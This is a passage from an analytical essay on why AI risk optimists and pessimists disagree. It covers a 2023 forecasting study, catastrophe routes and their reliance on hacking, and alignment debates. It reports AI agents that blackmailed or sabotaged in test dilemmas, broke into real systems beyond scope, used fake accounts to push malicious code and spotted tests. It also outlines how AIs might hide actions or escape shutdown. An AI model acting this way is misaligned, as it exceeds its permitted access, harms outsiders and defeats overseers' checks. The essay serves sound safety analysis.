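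An official war lasting at least a year between any two of the United States, China, Russia and the EU would double the pessimists' estimate. Of the questions due by 2030, only the one about alignment researchers was more informative for them.

The growth question was worth more to the pessimists than any other, at 8.9% of the maximum. A yes required world output in some year before the end of 2070 to be more than 15% above its previous peak. Unlike the invented Alice and Bob, the real participants did not agree that such growth would be deadly. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. "Vincent", a pessimist, would put the risk at 60% after a yes, because growth that fast implies very powerful AI. "Stella", also a pessimist, would put it at 1%, because the rules excluded anything produced by AI beyond human control, so a yes would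 mean that people had kept control of very powerful AI.

The policies came from a list of twelve ideas for the US government by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The pessimists' estimates differed by almost ten points, 18% against 27.8%, depending on whether five of the policies were adopted by the end of 2030, but learning the outcome would barely change the disagreement between the groups. Questions about ordinary economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems before release had no value for the median person in either group.

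### What the disagreement was about in the long run

No single question due by 2030 accounted for much of the gap. From the written arguments, Rosenberg and colleagues identify four longer-run beliefs behind it:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant domain
- how common it will be for AI systems to develop goals that could lead to human extinction
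- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The list does not include the cyber offense-defense balance, although hacking can fall under the third item. Vincent argued that an AI could wipe out most of humanity even if it were still worse than people at many things, provided it was superhuman at finding unknown software flaws and could copy itself.

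In a survey during the project, the pessimists and optimists differed most on the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% and 0.02%. For extinction through accidents and side effects, their medians were 3% and 0.01%. They were much closer on humans deliberately using AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%. If the worry about cyber is mainly that criminals and hostile states will get better tools, it belongs with this last and smallest disagreement.

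The two sides agreed that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2100. The median optimist gave a 90% chance, and the median pessimist 88%, that AI would by then outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among the pessimists and 2450 among the optimists, three of whom said never. Between these two milestones, the optimists expect many remaining tasks to still need people, robotics to progress slowly, and perhaps society to decide not to use the technology widely. They gave such a decision a 20% chance this century, while the pessimists gave it 4%.

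The disagreement was also smaller when the survey asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The optimists put the chance that AI would cause at least one such outcome within a thousand years at 30%, and the pessimists put it at 40%. The pessimists placed most of that probability before 2100 and the optimists placed most of it after, so the two groups disagreed partly about timing.

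These disagreements stem from the two groups' different defaults. "Teshi", a pessimist, said optimists list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, which gives a low risk, while pessimists do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which gives a high risk. Rosenberg and colleagues add that pessimists put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that pessimists have to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the pessimists' failure to convince people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that their argument is wrong too.

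### How much the cyber result can support

The cyber question was about damage, so knowing whether attackers or defenders had the advantage would not settle the answer. If attackers could break into almost anything but mostly stole money and secrets, and nobody got hurt, the answer would be no. If defenders were well ahead but criminals used AI as routinely as email, AI would figure in most of the costliest attacks that still succeeded. One bad breach at a poorly protected hospital, with or without AI, would then make the answer yes. The question also covered less than seven years of a forecast that runs to 2100.

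Each person also spent only ten minutes on it, and there are signs that this was too little. After ten minutes, the optimists' median chance that the US would be implementing at least *four* of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas by 2030 was 15%. After about an hour, they put the chance of at least *five* at 50%, although five is harder to reach. Another question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes, the median pessimist would have raised the estimate of existential catastrophe to 37% if both happened. After an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than most pessimists' initial estimates.

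Only eighteen people answered the cyber question, too few to distinguish small differences. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data at random to see how much the rankings depended on chance. The questions about growth and alignment researchers stayed near the top for the pessimists, but much of the order further down was noise. They also never asked how combinations of outcomes would change the forecasts. A harmful wave of cyberattacks might matter little by itself but a lot if METR also found that models can evade shutdown.

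People may not know what would change their minds, either. The pessimists often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention. Since most of them gave all-things-considered answers, "no change" could also mean that good news about something else had offset a real danger from hacking.

The result is therefore decent evidence that these forecasters did not see harmful cyberattacks in the 2020s as a guide to the rest of the century, but much weaker evidence that they would dismiss a lasting advantage for attackers, because nobody asked them about one.

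### Questions that can resolve early

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so before then they can only resolve as yes. The cyber question can't resolve early even as yes, because a more expensive attack could still change the list of ten.

The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems still unsolved in 2023. A panel would judge whether the key pieces of the solution came from prompts to an AI system.

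The optimists had given this a 20% chance and the pessimists 10%. Seven of the eight pessimists who answered said that a yes would make them *more* worried, even though the group's median forecast of the risk was slightly lower given a yes (20%) than given a no (23.8%). The medians differ in the opposite direction because they don't track the same person from one answer to the other. Six of the nine optimists said a yes would make no difference. If they all meant what they said in 2023, a yes widens the gap between the two groups.

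The forecasters also estimated the chance that developers would try to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behavior, such as hacking or getting around its developers' limits. The pessimists put the chance at 30% and the optimists at 5%. This question can also resolve early, but it is harder to judge. If a developer paused a model for a week or two after it got onto the internet without permission, a judge would have to decide whether the model had been seeking power and whether a short pause counts as disabling it.

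## Which routes to catastrophe need hacking and which do not

The forecasters in the 2023 study may have cared little about harmful cyberattacks because the catastrophes they had in mind don't depend on them. To judge whether that is reasonable, we can go through the main routes to catastrophe and ask which steps would fail if nobody could break into a computer. Hacking here means getting into a system against its owner's wishes, through a software flaw or by tricking an employee out of a password. Misusing access that the owner gave is not hacking, and the distinction matters because owners are giving AI a lot of access.

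### AI takes control

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could. Whether they would want to is part of the disagreement about alignment. Their main strength would be numbers. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

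People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need a base that is safe from shutdown. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers and buying property for them. If they already ran a government's drones, they could defend some territory. They could also exploit security holes in their own company's servers to make it look as if they were working honestly. Only the last of these is hacking. When they finally attacked, they could disable everyone else's equipment by hacking, but they could also build more military equipment or develop new weapons.

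All this assumes that people have put AI to work throughout the economy. Karnofsky also considers a more careful world, in which only a few human-level AIs are running. In that world, a single AI would have to hack into enough servers to copy itself before it could recruit people and earn money. He concludes that the AI to worry about there is one that can find enough security holes. If defenders won, the AI would fail at the hacking step unless a person let it out. Good security therefore helps most when people are also cautious about using AI.

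A cyber advantage for defenders helps less in a world full of AI. RAND, a policy research organization, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger. If defenders are favored, outsiders can't send that update, but the manufacturer still can, and so can an AI that the manufacturer has put in charge of updates. If defenders are favored because AI does the defending, owners would be safe from outsiders but would depend on their own AI being aligned.

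Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, asked a narrower question with two colleagues: could AI kill every human being? Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to carry on without people

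Hacking could give an AI control of the physical systems and help it hide. Since the team considers all four conditions essential, denying an AI that control would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. But an AI with money and human helpers might get control without hacking.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need special technology or have to act quickly. Past genocides show that killing a population already under control takes little technology. If that is right, the hard part is gaining control, and hacking matters as much as it does in each of Karnofsky's two worlds.

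### Biological attack

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks from source to harm. Cyber offense is one, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are another. Chin's examples of catastrophic harm include several million deaths, a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. The biological route has few steps. A person who means harm uses an AI model's dangerous biological knowledge and releases a pathogen that kills many people.

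A break-in could matter when an attacker wants to steal a model. Developers can build safeguards into a model that runs on their own servers and watch for misuse. A thief who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it can do, escapes the monitoring and can try to remove the safeguards. But an attacker might instead talk a guarded model into helping, or download a model its developer has released publicly. Of the six measures Chin lists against deliberate misuse, two concern the security of models and computers. The rest include checking who customers are and detecting malicious use.

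The benefit of a win for defenders depends on how far downloadable models lag behind guarded ones. If downloadable models catch up within a year, even perfect security would delay access to the same capabilities by at most a year. A win for attackers could also make an epidemic worse, because hospitals would have to respond to it with unreliable computers. Either outcome would not settle how much biological uplift the models provide.

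### Seizing power, and losing it slowly

People who seize power by force have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning and weapons design. None of these routes requires hacking, because the plotters already control the AI.

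Outsiders, by contrast, might use hacking to stage a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* considers what happens as the hacking abilities of Mythos, an advanced AI model, spread to other models. A small group could then disrupt important digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment, so a coup would need fewer plotters. This is plausible if cyber offense has the advantage, although a group that paralyzed a government would still have to get people to obey its orders.

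If defenders are favored, outsiders lose most of that chance, and it becomes harder to plant a secret loyalty in someone else's model. But good security would also protect a usurper's systems from opponents and help limit access to the best AI to a few people, a danger Davidson and co-authors describe. A defensive advantage could therefore make a coup by outsiders less likely and a coup by insiders more likely.

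*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route with no plotters. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to function. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight will lose to those that don't. People then lose wages, and so lose influence as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that benefit can spend some of their profits on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes the process hard to reverse.

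Companies and governments could do all of this legally and without hacking. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if people remain comfortable. It would not be one under the 2023 study's definition, as long as population and output stayed high. Two people could therefore expect the same future and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

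Better security might speed up people's loss of influence to AI, because companies will hand more over to AI if they trust that nobody can hijack it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Constant successful cyberattacks could interrupt that progress.

### War between major powers

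*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command (letting subordinates decide how to carry out an order) and cyber resilience. Only the last is about cyber. Even if the cyber balance were settled, AI could give a government large numbers of cheap drones or better ways to hide its forces, and so lead it to believe it would win a war.

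Hacking matters more for a nuclear war that nobody intended. Nuclear and conventional forces share some satellites and networks, so an intrusion aimed at conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves little time to find out what an intruder wanted. But governments have put up with decades of cyberattacks without serious escalation. Senior US commanders have also judged the cyber threat to today's nuclear command systems to be small, partly because old equipment has few connections, though newer equipment will probably have more.

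Vermeer's team thinks that even launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Such a launch could still easily kill more than 10% of humanity. Hacking therefore matters more to estimates of global catastrophe than to estimates of extinction, at least for the nuclear route.

### The routes compared

| Route | Where a break-in matters | If defenders are favored | If attackers are favored | What stays in dispute |
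|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control, few AIs running | Making the first copies | Much harder | Much easier | Whether AI would try, and whether a person would help it |
| AI takes control, AI in wide use | One option among several | Somewhat harder | Easier | Whether AI would try, and how much people hand over |
| Biological attack | Stealing a guarded model | Dangerous models spread more slowly | Safeguards protect less | Size of the uplift, and danger from downloadable models |
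| Coup by insiders | Nowhere | Perhaps easier | Opponents can fight back | Who controls the AI, and who can stop them |
| Coup by outsiders | Disrupting the government | Much harder | Fewer plotters needed | Whether people would obey |
| Gradual loss of influence | Nowhere | Perhaps faster | Perhaps slower | Whether institutions would protect people's influence |
| War between major powers | Setting off an accidental nuclear crisis | Fewer accidents | More accidents | Rivalry, and AI's other military uses |

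How much cyber matters depends on how much of the danger comes from each route in this table, not on how many routes need hacking. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from a careful world with a few AIs should care a great deal about cyber, even though most of the other routes hardly depend on it. The routes also overlap, since an AI trying to take control might use a pathogen.

### Whether other means would replace hacking

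The best argument that cyber matters more than the table suggests draws on *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), which explains why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what an attack will do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts, which has limited attackers the most. If so, the modest harm from past cyberattacks is a poor basis for predicting future harm.

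Many simultaneous cyberattacks could cause kinds of damage that single attacks have not. RAND has written an exercise scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. A long failure of power and water in many countries could kill enormous numbers of people without any pathogen or nuclear weapon. Stolen models would add to the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of some fifty experts. Participants said security at many leading AI developers was closer to a university's or a startup's than to that of an organization guarding national secrets. They worried that stolen models would reach groups that could never train them.

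The usual reply is that an attacker who can't hack will do something else. Participants at the same meeting expected defenders to use AI to close software holes, and attackers to turn to deceiving people. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because an attacker who gets in by tricking an employee out of a password has still beaten the defenders. If defenders are favored, that trick rarely works either. The methods that could replace hacking need no break-in, such as hiring people, bribing an official who has the right to give an order, or using access that an owner has granted. Criminals also have more alternatives than someone planning a catastrophe, since a thief who can't rob one company can rob another, while a plotter who needs a particular power grid can't switch targets.

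How well these other means work depends on the AI's ability. Suppose a route has three steps, and an AI can complete each one either by hacking or in some other way. Hacking succeeds at a step 5% of the time if defenders are favored, whatever the AI's ability. If attackers are favored, it succeeds 50% of the time for a limited AI and 90% for a very capable one. The other means succeed 10% of the time for the limited AI and 90% for the very capable one. If the two methods fail independently, the chance of completing a step is 1 − (1 − h)(1 − s), where *h* is the chance for hacking and *s* the chance for other means. These invented numbers give:

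| | One step, attackers favored | One step, defenders favored | All three, attackers favored | All three, defenders favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 55% | 14.5% | 16.6% | 0.3% |
| Very capable AI | 99% | 90.5% | 97% | 74% |

A win for defenders removes almost all of the danger from the limited AI and about a quarter of the danger from the very capable one. The drop in percentage points is larger for the very capable AI, 23 against 16, because its danger starts much higher. The reply that an AI could use other means is therefore good for AI that can persuade, plan and earn money about as well as it can hack, but poor for AI that is good at little except hacking.

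The calculation probably overstates a little how well the other means would work when hacking fails. Strict checks on who may do what stop some intruders and some corrupt insiders, so the two methods would tend to fail together. But the limited AI's 10% assumes that people have not already given it much access. An AI that the owner has put in charge of a power grid doesn't need to hack its way in or persuade anyone. Karnofsky's AIs have only human-level abilities, and they rely on their numbers and on the access people grant them. So other means can replace hacking for very capable AI and for more limited AI that people have deployed widely, but mostly not for limited AI that people have tightly restricted.

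People who use limited AI to do harm can supplement it with their own abilities. A hostile state that can't steal a model can pay to train one, but a small terrorist group can't afford to, and it may have no substitute if no downloadable model is capable enough.

### How security shifts the other disagreements

Hacking also affects the risk of catastrophe indirectly, mainly through the theft of model weights. Nobody can recall stolen copies, but if developers can protect the weights, a dangerous model stays in a few places where its owner can study it, correct it or switch it off. Governments then have fewer organizations to supervise, and a leading developer can pause to work on alignment without fearing that a rival will steal its newest model and take the lead.

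Better security changes how much time people have and how many of them must cooperate, but not how hard alignment is or how fast AI can improve once it reaches human ability. Even that benefit is limited, because rivals can train their own models and some developers release theirs on purpose. Better security could also make governments complacent. Some of the pessimists in the 2023 study thought alarming test results would push governments to act, and governments would see fewer warning signs if few attacks succeeded.

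The invented pair of forecasters from the earlier comparison show how this can work. The pessimist put the chance of global catastrophe at 25% if attackers are favored and 15% if defenders are, and the optimist put it at 2% and 0.5%. They could have reached those figures by multiplying two others, the chance that developers build an AI that would cause a catastrophe unless stopped and the chance that nobody stops it:

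| | Pessimist | Optimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build such an AI | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Nobody stops it, attackers favored | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Nobody stops it, defenders favored | 30% | 10% | 3 |

The tenfold disagreement about what developers will build is the same whoever wins in cyberspace, but the disagreement about stopping it depends on who wins. If copies can spread everywhere, both people expect institutions to struggle. If the weights are secure, institutions have time, and the two disagree about whether institutions would use it. The argument about institutions therefore matters more to this pair if the cyber question is settled in favor of defenders.

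This effect is easy to count twice. The pessimist's estimate of the chance that nobody stops the AI falls from 50% to 30% because defenders won, so the all-else-equal reading counts that drop as an effect of cyber. When the pair compare their views of institutions, they should use the figures for one cyber outcome at a time. Otherwise they will credit institutions with time that came from better security.

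## How hard alignment is

The invented pair disagreed tenfold about whether developers will build an AI that would cause a catastrophe unless someone stopped it. Among real optimists and pessimists, much of that disagreement is about alignment. But "alignment is hard" can answer any of three questions:

1. Do present methods give today's AI the aims its developers intend?
2. Will developers' methods still work once AI is more capable than the people overseeing it?
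3. If the methods fail, will the result be a catastrophe, or faults that people can find and repair?

Optimists and pessimists about alignment agree most about today's AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post first written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Many optimists would agree about current models. They also accept that nobody has solved alignment for AI far beyond human ability, and people from both camps have signed a joint essay calling alignment unsolved. The camps disagree about whether today's methods will keep working and how bad a failure would be.

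In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar division when judging a single company. Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches, while someone who thinks they are much harder than that sees a grim outlook for everyone.

The pair's figures of 50% and 5% for building such an AI could come from beliefs like these:

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
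|---|---|---|
| Present methods work on today's AI | 70% | 70% |
| Methods fail later, if they work today | 77% | 19% |
| Methods fail later, if they don't work today | 87% | 39% |
| Methods fail later, overall | 80% | 25% |
| A failure would lead to catastrophe unless someone stopped the AI | 62.5% | 20% |
| Developers build such an AI | 50% | 5% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. If both people learned for certain that present methods work, their final figures would fall only to 48% and 3.8%, and if they learned that the methods don't work, the figures would rise to 54% and 7.8%. Their tenfold disagreement comes in roughly equal parts from whether methods will fail later (a ratio of 3.2) and how serious a failure would be (a ratio of 3.1).

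This exercise can mislead if someone counts the same doubt twice. A pessimist who expects AI to hide its faults could take that as a reason to think alignment methods will fail or as a reason to think failures will be serious. Using it to lower both estimates of safety would exaggerate the danger.

### The pessimist argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, it goes like this:

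1. Developers grow AI systems instead of writing them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can read the system's aims from those numbers.
2. Training on long, difficult tasks favors systems that pursue goals persistently, because persistence gets results.
3. The goals a system acquires need not be the ones its developers wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide almost none.
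4. An AI far more capable than people would pursue its own goals by gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing it or switching it off. People would lose that contest.
5. Developers can't rehearse for it. They can safely test only AI that is too weak to take over, so the first AI strong enough to do so will face a choice that no test has reproduced.

Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that anyone who builds such an AI with anything like present methods will kill everyone.

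The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an imperfect match between an AI's goals and human goals would be deadly. Evolution gave people a love of sweeteners, which shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not that a carefully trained AI's goals would be incompatible with human survival. Optimists reply that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they are training, plan ahead and try again with better examples. Pessimists answer that developers can correct only the faults they notice, and that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to hide its faults.

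The claim that nobody can rehearse the dangerous situation is harder to dismiss, but one can accept it without accepting the book's conclusion. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) calls the basic difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely test this by offering it a real one. Carlsmith proposes making the AI follow instructions where it could not succeed in going rogue, and checking that it isn't faking good behavior there. Developers would then study how its behavior carries over to other kinds of situations, until they could justifiably trust it in dangerous ones. Finally, they would need to give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

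Carlsmith considers all of these steps except the last deeply challenging, and hopes AI will do much of the research. The steps are more a list of problems than a plan, but they show how evidence from safe situations could be useful. If the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, developers can study smaller changes in circumstances and learn what tends to go wrong.

### The optimist argument

Optimists emphasize that people design AI. Developers choose the training data, decide what to reward, and can retrain a model that behaves badly. They also release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Optimists therefore expect the first signs of a failing alignment method to appear in a model too weak to do great harm, so developers can fix the fault before building a stronger one.

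A model with slightly wrong aims also need not be free to act on them. Its owner can limit its access, monitor it with other software, require a person to approve important actions, and switch it off. These safeguards work outside the model, so they don't depend on anyone understanding its aims. Each generation of AI can also help people test and supervise the next. On this view, alignment failures will resemble the faults of other complicated technologies, which cause accidents, sometimes fatal ones, and are then fixed.

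This argument depends most on faults appearing early. Pessimists reply that a capable model may recognize a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. A repair might also teach the model only to avoid the behavior the test measures. And people tend to loosen safeguards on systems that have worked well, so an AI could have a great deal of access by the time it first misbehaves seriously.

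Optimists can answer that concealment takes skill, so some AIs should try to hide their aims and get caught before any AI can do it perfectly. This is plausible if AI abilities improve slowly, but less so if they jump, which is one reason the disputes over alignment and takeoff speed are hard to separate.

Some people at the leading developers share much of the pessimists' concern. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), notes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that company leaders regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They defend building such machines by saying they can do it more safely than their competitors. Anyone who believes this makes a large difference must also think that careful engineering can solve most of the problem.

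### Whether good behavior carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment training affects behavior in situations unlike the training. They gave Claude models fictional dilemmas in which the model, working on its own, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the main comparison, they trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different sets of examples.

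| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same again, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of correct behavior did little by themselves, but examples that also explained the reasons did much more. Examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, even though the AI has to act in the test. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. Harmful choices rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave.

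In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

So far this evidence favors the optimists, but the same study also shows that a good test score can mislead developers about whether their training worked. Models trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test scored much better on it, but no better on separate audits for other misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it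 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A model's behavior also depends on the character it is playing. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in stories that gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. A pessimist can argue that the training improved a character the model plays but doesn't guarantee that the model will always play that character.

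In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about the intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had read. Both camps can use this result. It gives developers another way to shape a model's values, but it also means that the same examples of good behavior can produce different values, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about goals.

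By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had given a less optimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, because Lindsey describes what usually happens, while they showed that some methods, though not the obvious one, generalize well on particular tests of older models. A statement of research priorities is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one comes from people with wide access to newer models and no obvious interest in making their employer's training look bad.

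How quickly developers can repair a fault also matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. Working on one fault at a time, each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

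This is good evidence that AI can speed up repairs once people know how to measure a fault, but little evidence that it can help with faults nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that they chose a relatively safe job to automate, because a benchmark rather than a fallible person decided whether each repair had worked. Pessimists worry most about AI doing work that people can't check and have no benchmark for.

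### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause catastrophe, for several separate reasons. It says the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that no one has noticed. It also says safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment Anthropic already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has unknown misalignment that affects everything it does, which is the case pessimists fear most.

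METR, the testing organization from the 2023 forecasting question, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

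Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

Optimists can cite the verdict that AI systems were safe in July 2026, but pessimists can cite the reason for it, which matters more for a forecast that runs to 2100. To the extent that the systems were safe because their abilities were limited, their safety is poor evidence that alignment methods work and doesn't show how more capable systems will behave.

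That protection may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review from November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low, though not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic's rating was "low". The two reports may not use these words on the same scale, so the change is at most a hint of rising risk.

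### Agents that broke the rules

In 2026, developers published cases of AI agents misbehaving outside fictional stories. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people's systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Most of the available details are about tests of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones. Anthropic found the fourth incident after gathering more transcripts to share with METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as severe.

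The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. The model ran without the protections against hacking that come with Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

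These cases bear most directly on whether present alignment methods work, since nobody intended the models to attack strangers. A model that believed it was in a simulation had some excuse, although a careful person might have noticed how real the simulation looked. The AISI case is harder to excuse as a mistake about the surroundings, because the internet access was deliberate. But neither case shows a model pursuing a secret goal of its own. Determination to finish an assigned task, combined with too little regard for limits, would be enough to explain both.

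That explanation is only partly comforting. An AI could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone, and pessimists already expect training to reward persistence. But people found these faults, published them and could try to correct them, much as optimists predict.

### Why one result supports both camps

According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's first public interpretation of its incidents, in a letter to Congress, was that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they broke into them.

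Good test results are just as ambiguous. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the tests.

The disagreement is about how often a misaligned model would pass a safety test. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think there is a 30% chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and both expect a model with good aims to pass 95% of the time. The optimist thinks a model with dangerous aims would pass only 10% of the time, while the pessimist expects it to recognize the test and pass 80% of the time.

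| Chance that the model has dangerous aims | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 30% |
| After it passes | 4% | 27% |
| After it fails | 89% | 63% |

An optimist and a pessimist who start out equally worried about a model will disagree after it takes an alignment test, because the optimist trusts the test more. If the model passes, the optimist will be less worried about it than the pessimist, and if it fails, more worried. But the optimist also expects developers to retrain a model that fails, so a failure may barely change the optimist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

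By the rules of probability, a pessimist who becomes more worried when a model fails a test must become at least slightly less worried when it passes. An optimist who regards every incident as a repairable fault should be able to describe an incident that would not count as one.

Models' written reasoning used to help somewhat, since a model planning to deceive its testers might say so there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these succeed, the two people in the example could agree on how often a misaligned model would pass. Without such methods, people will keep interpreting each new model's good behavior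 differently.

### A survey of why experts disagree

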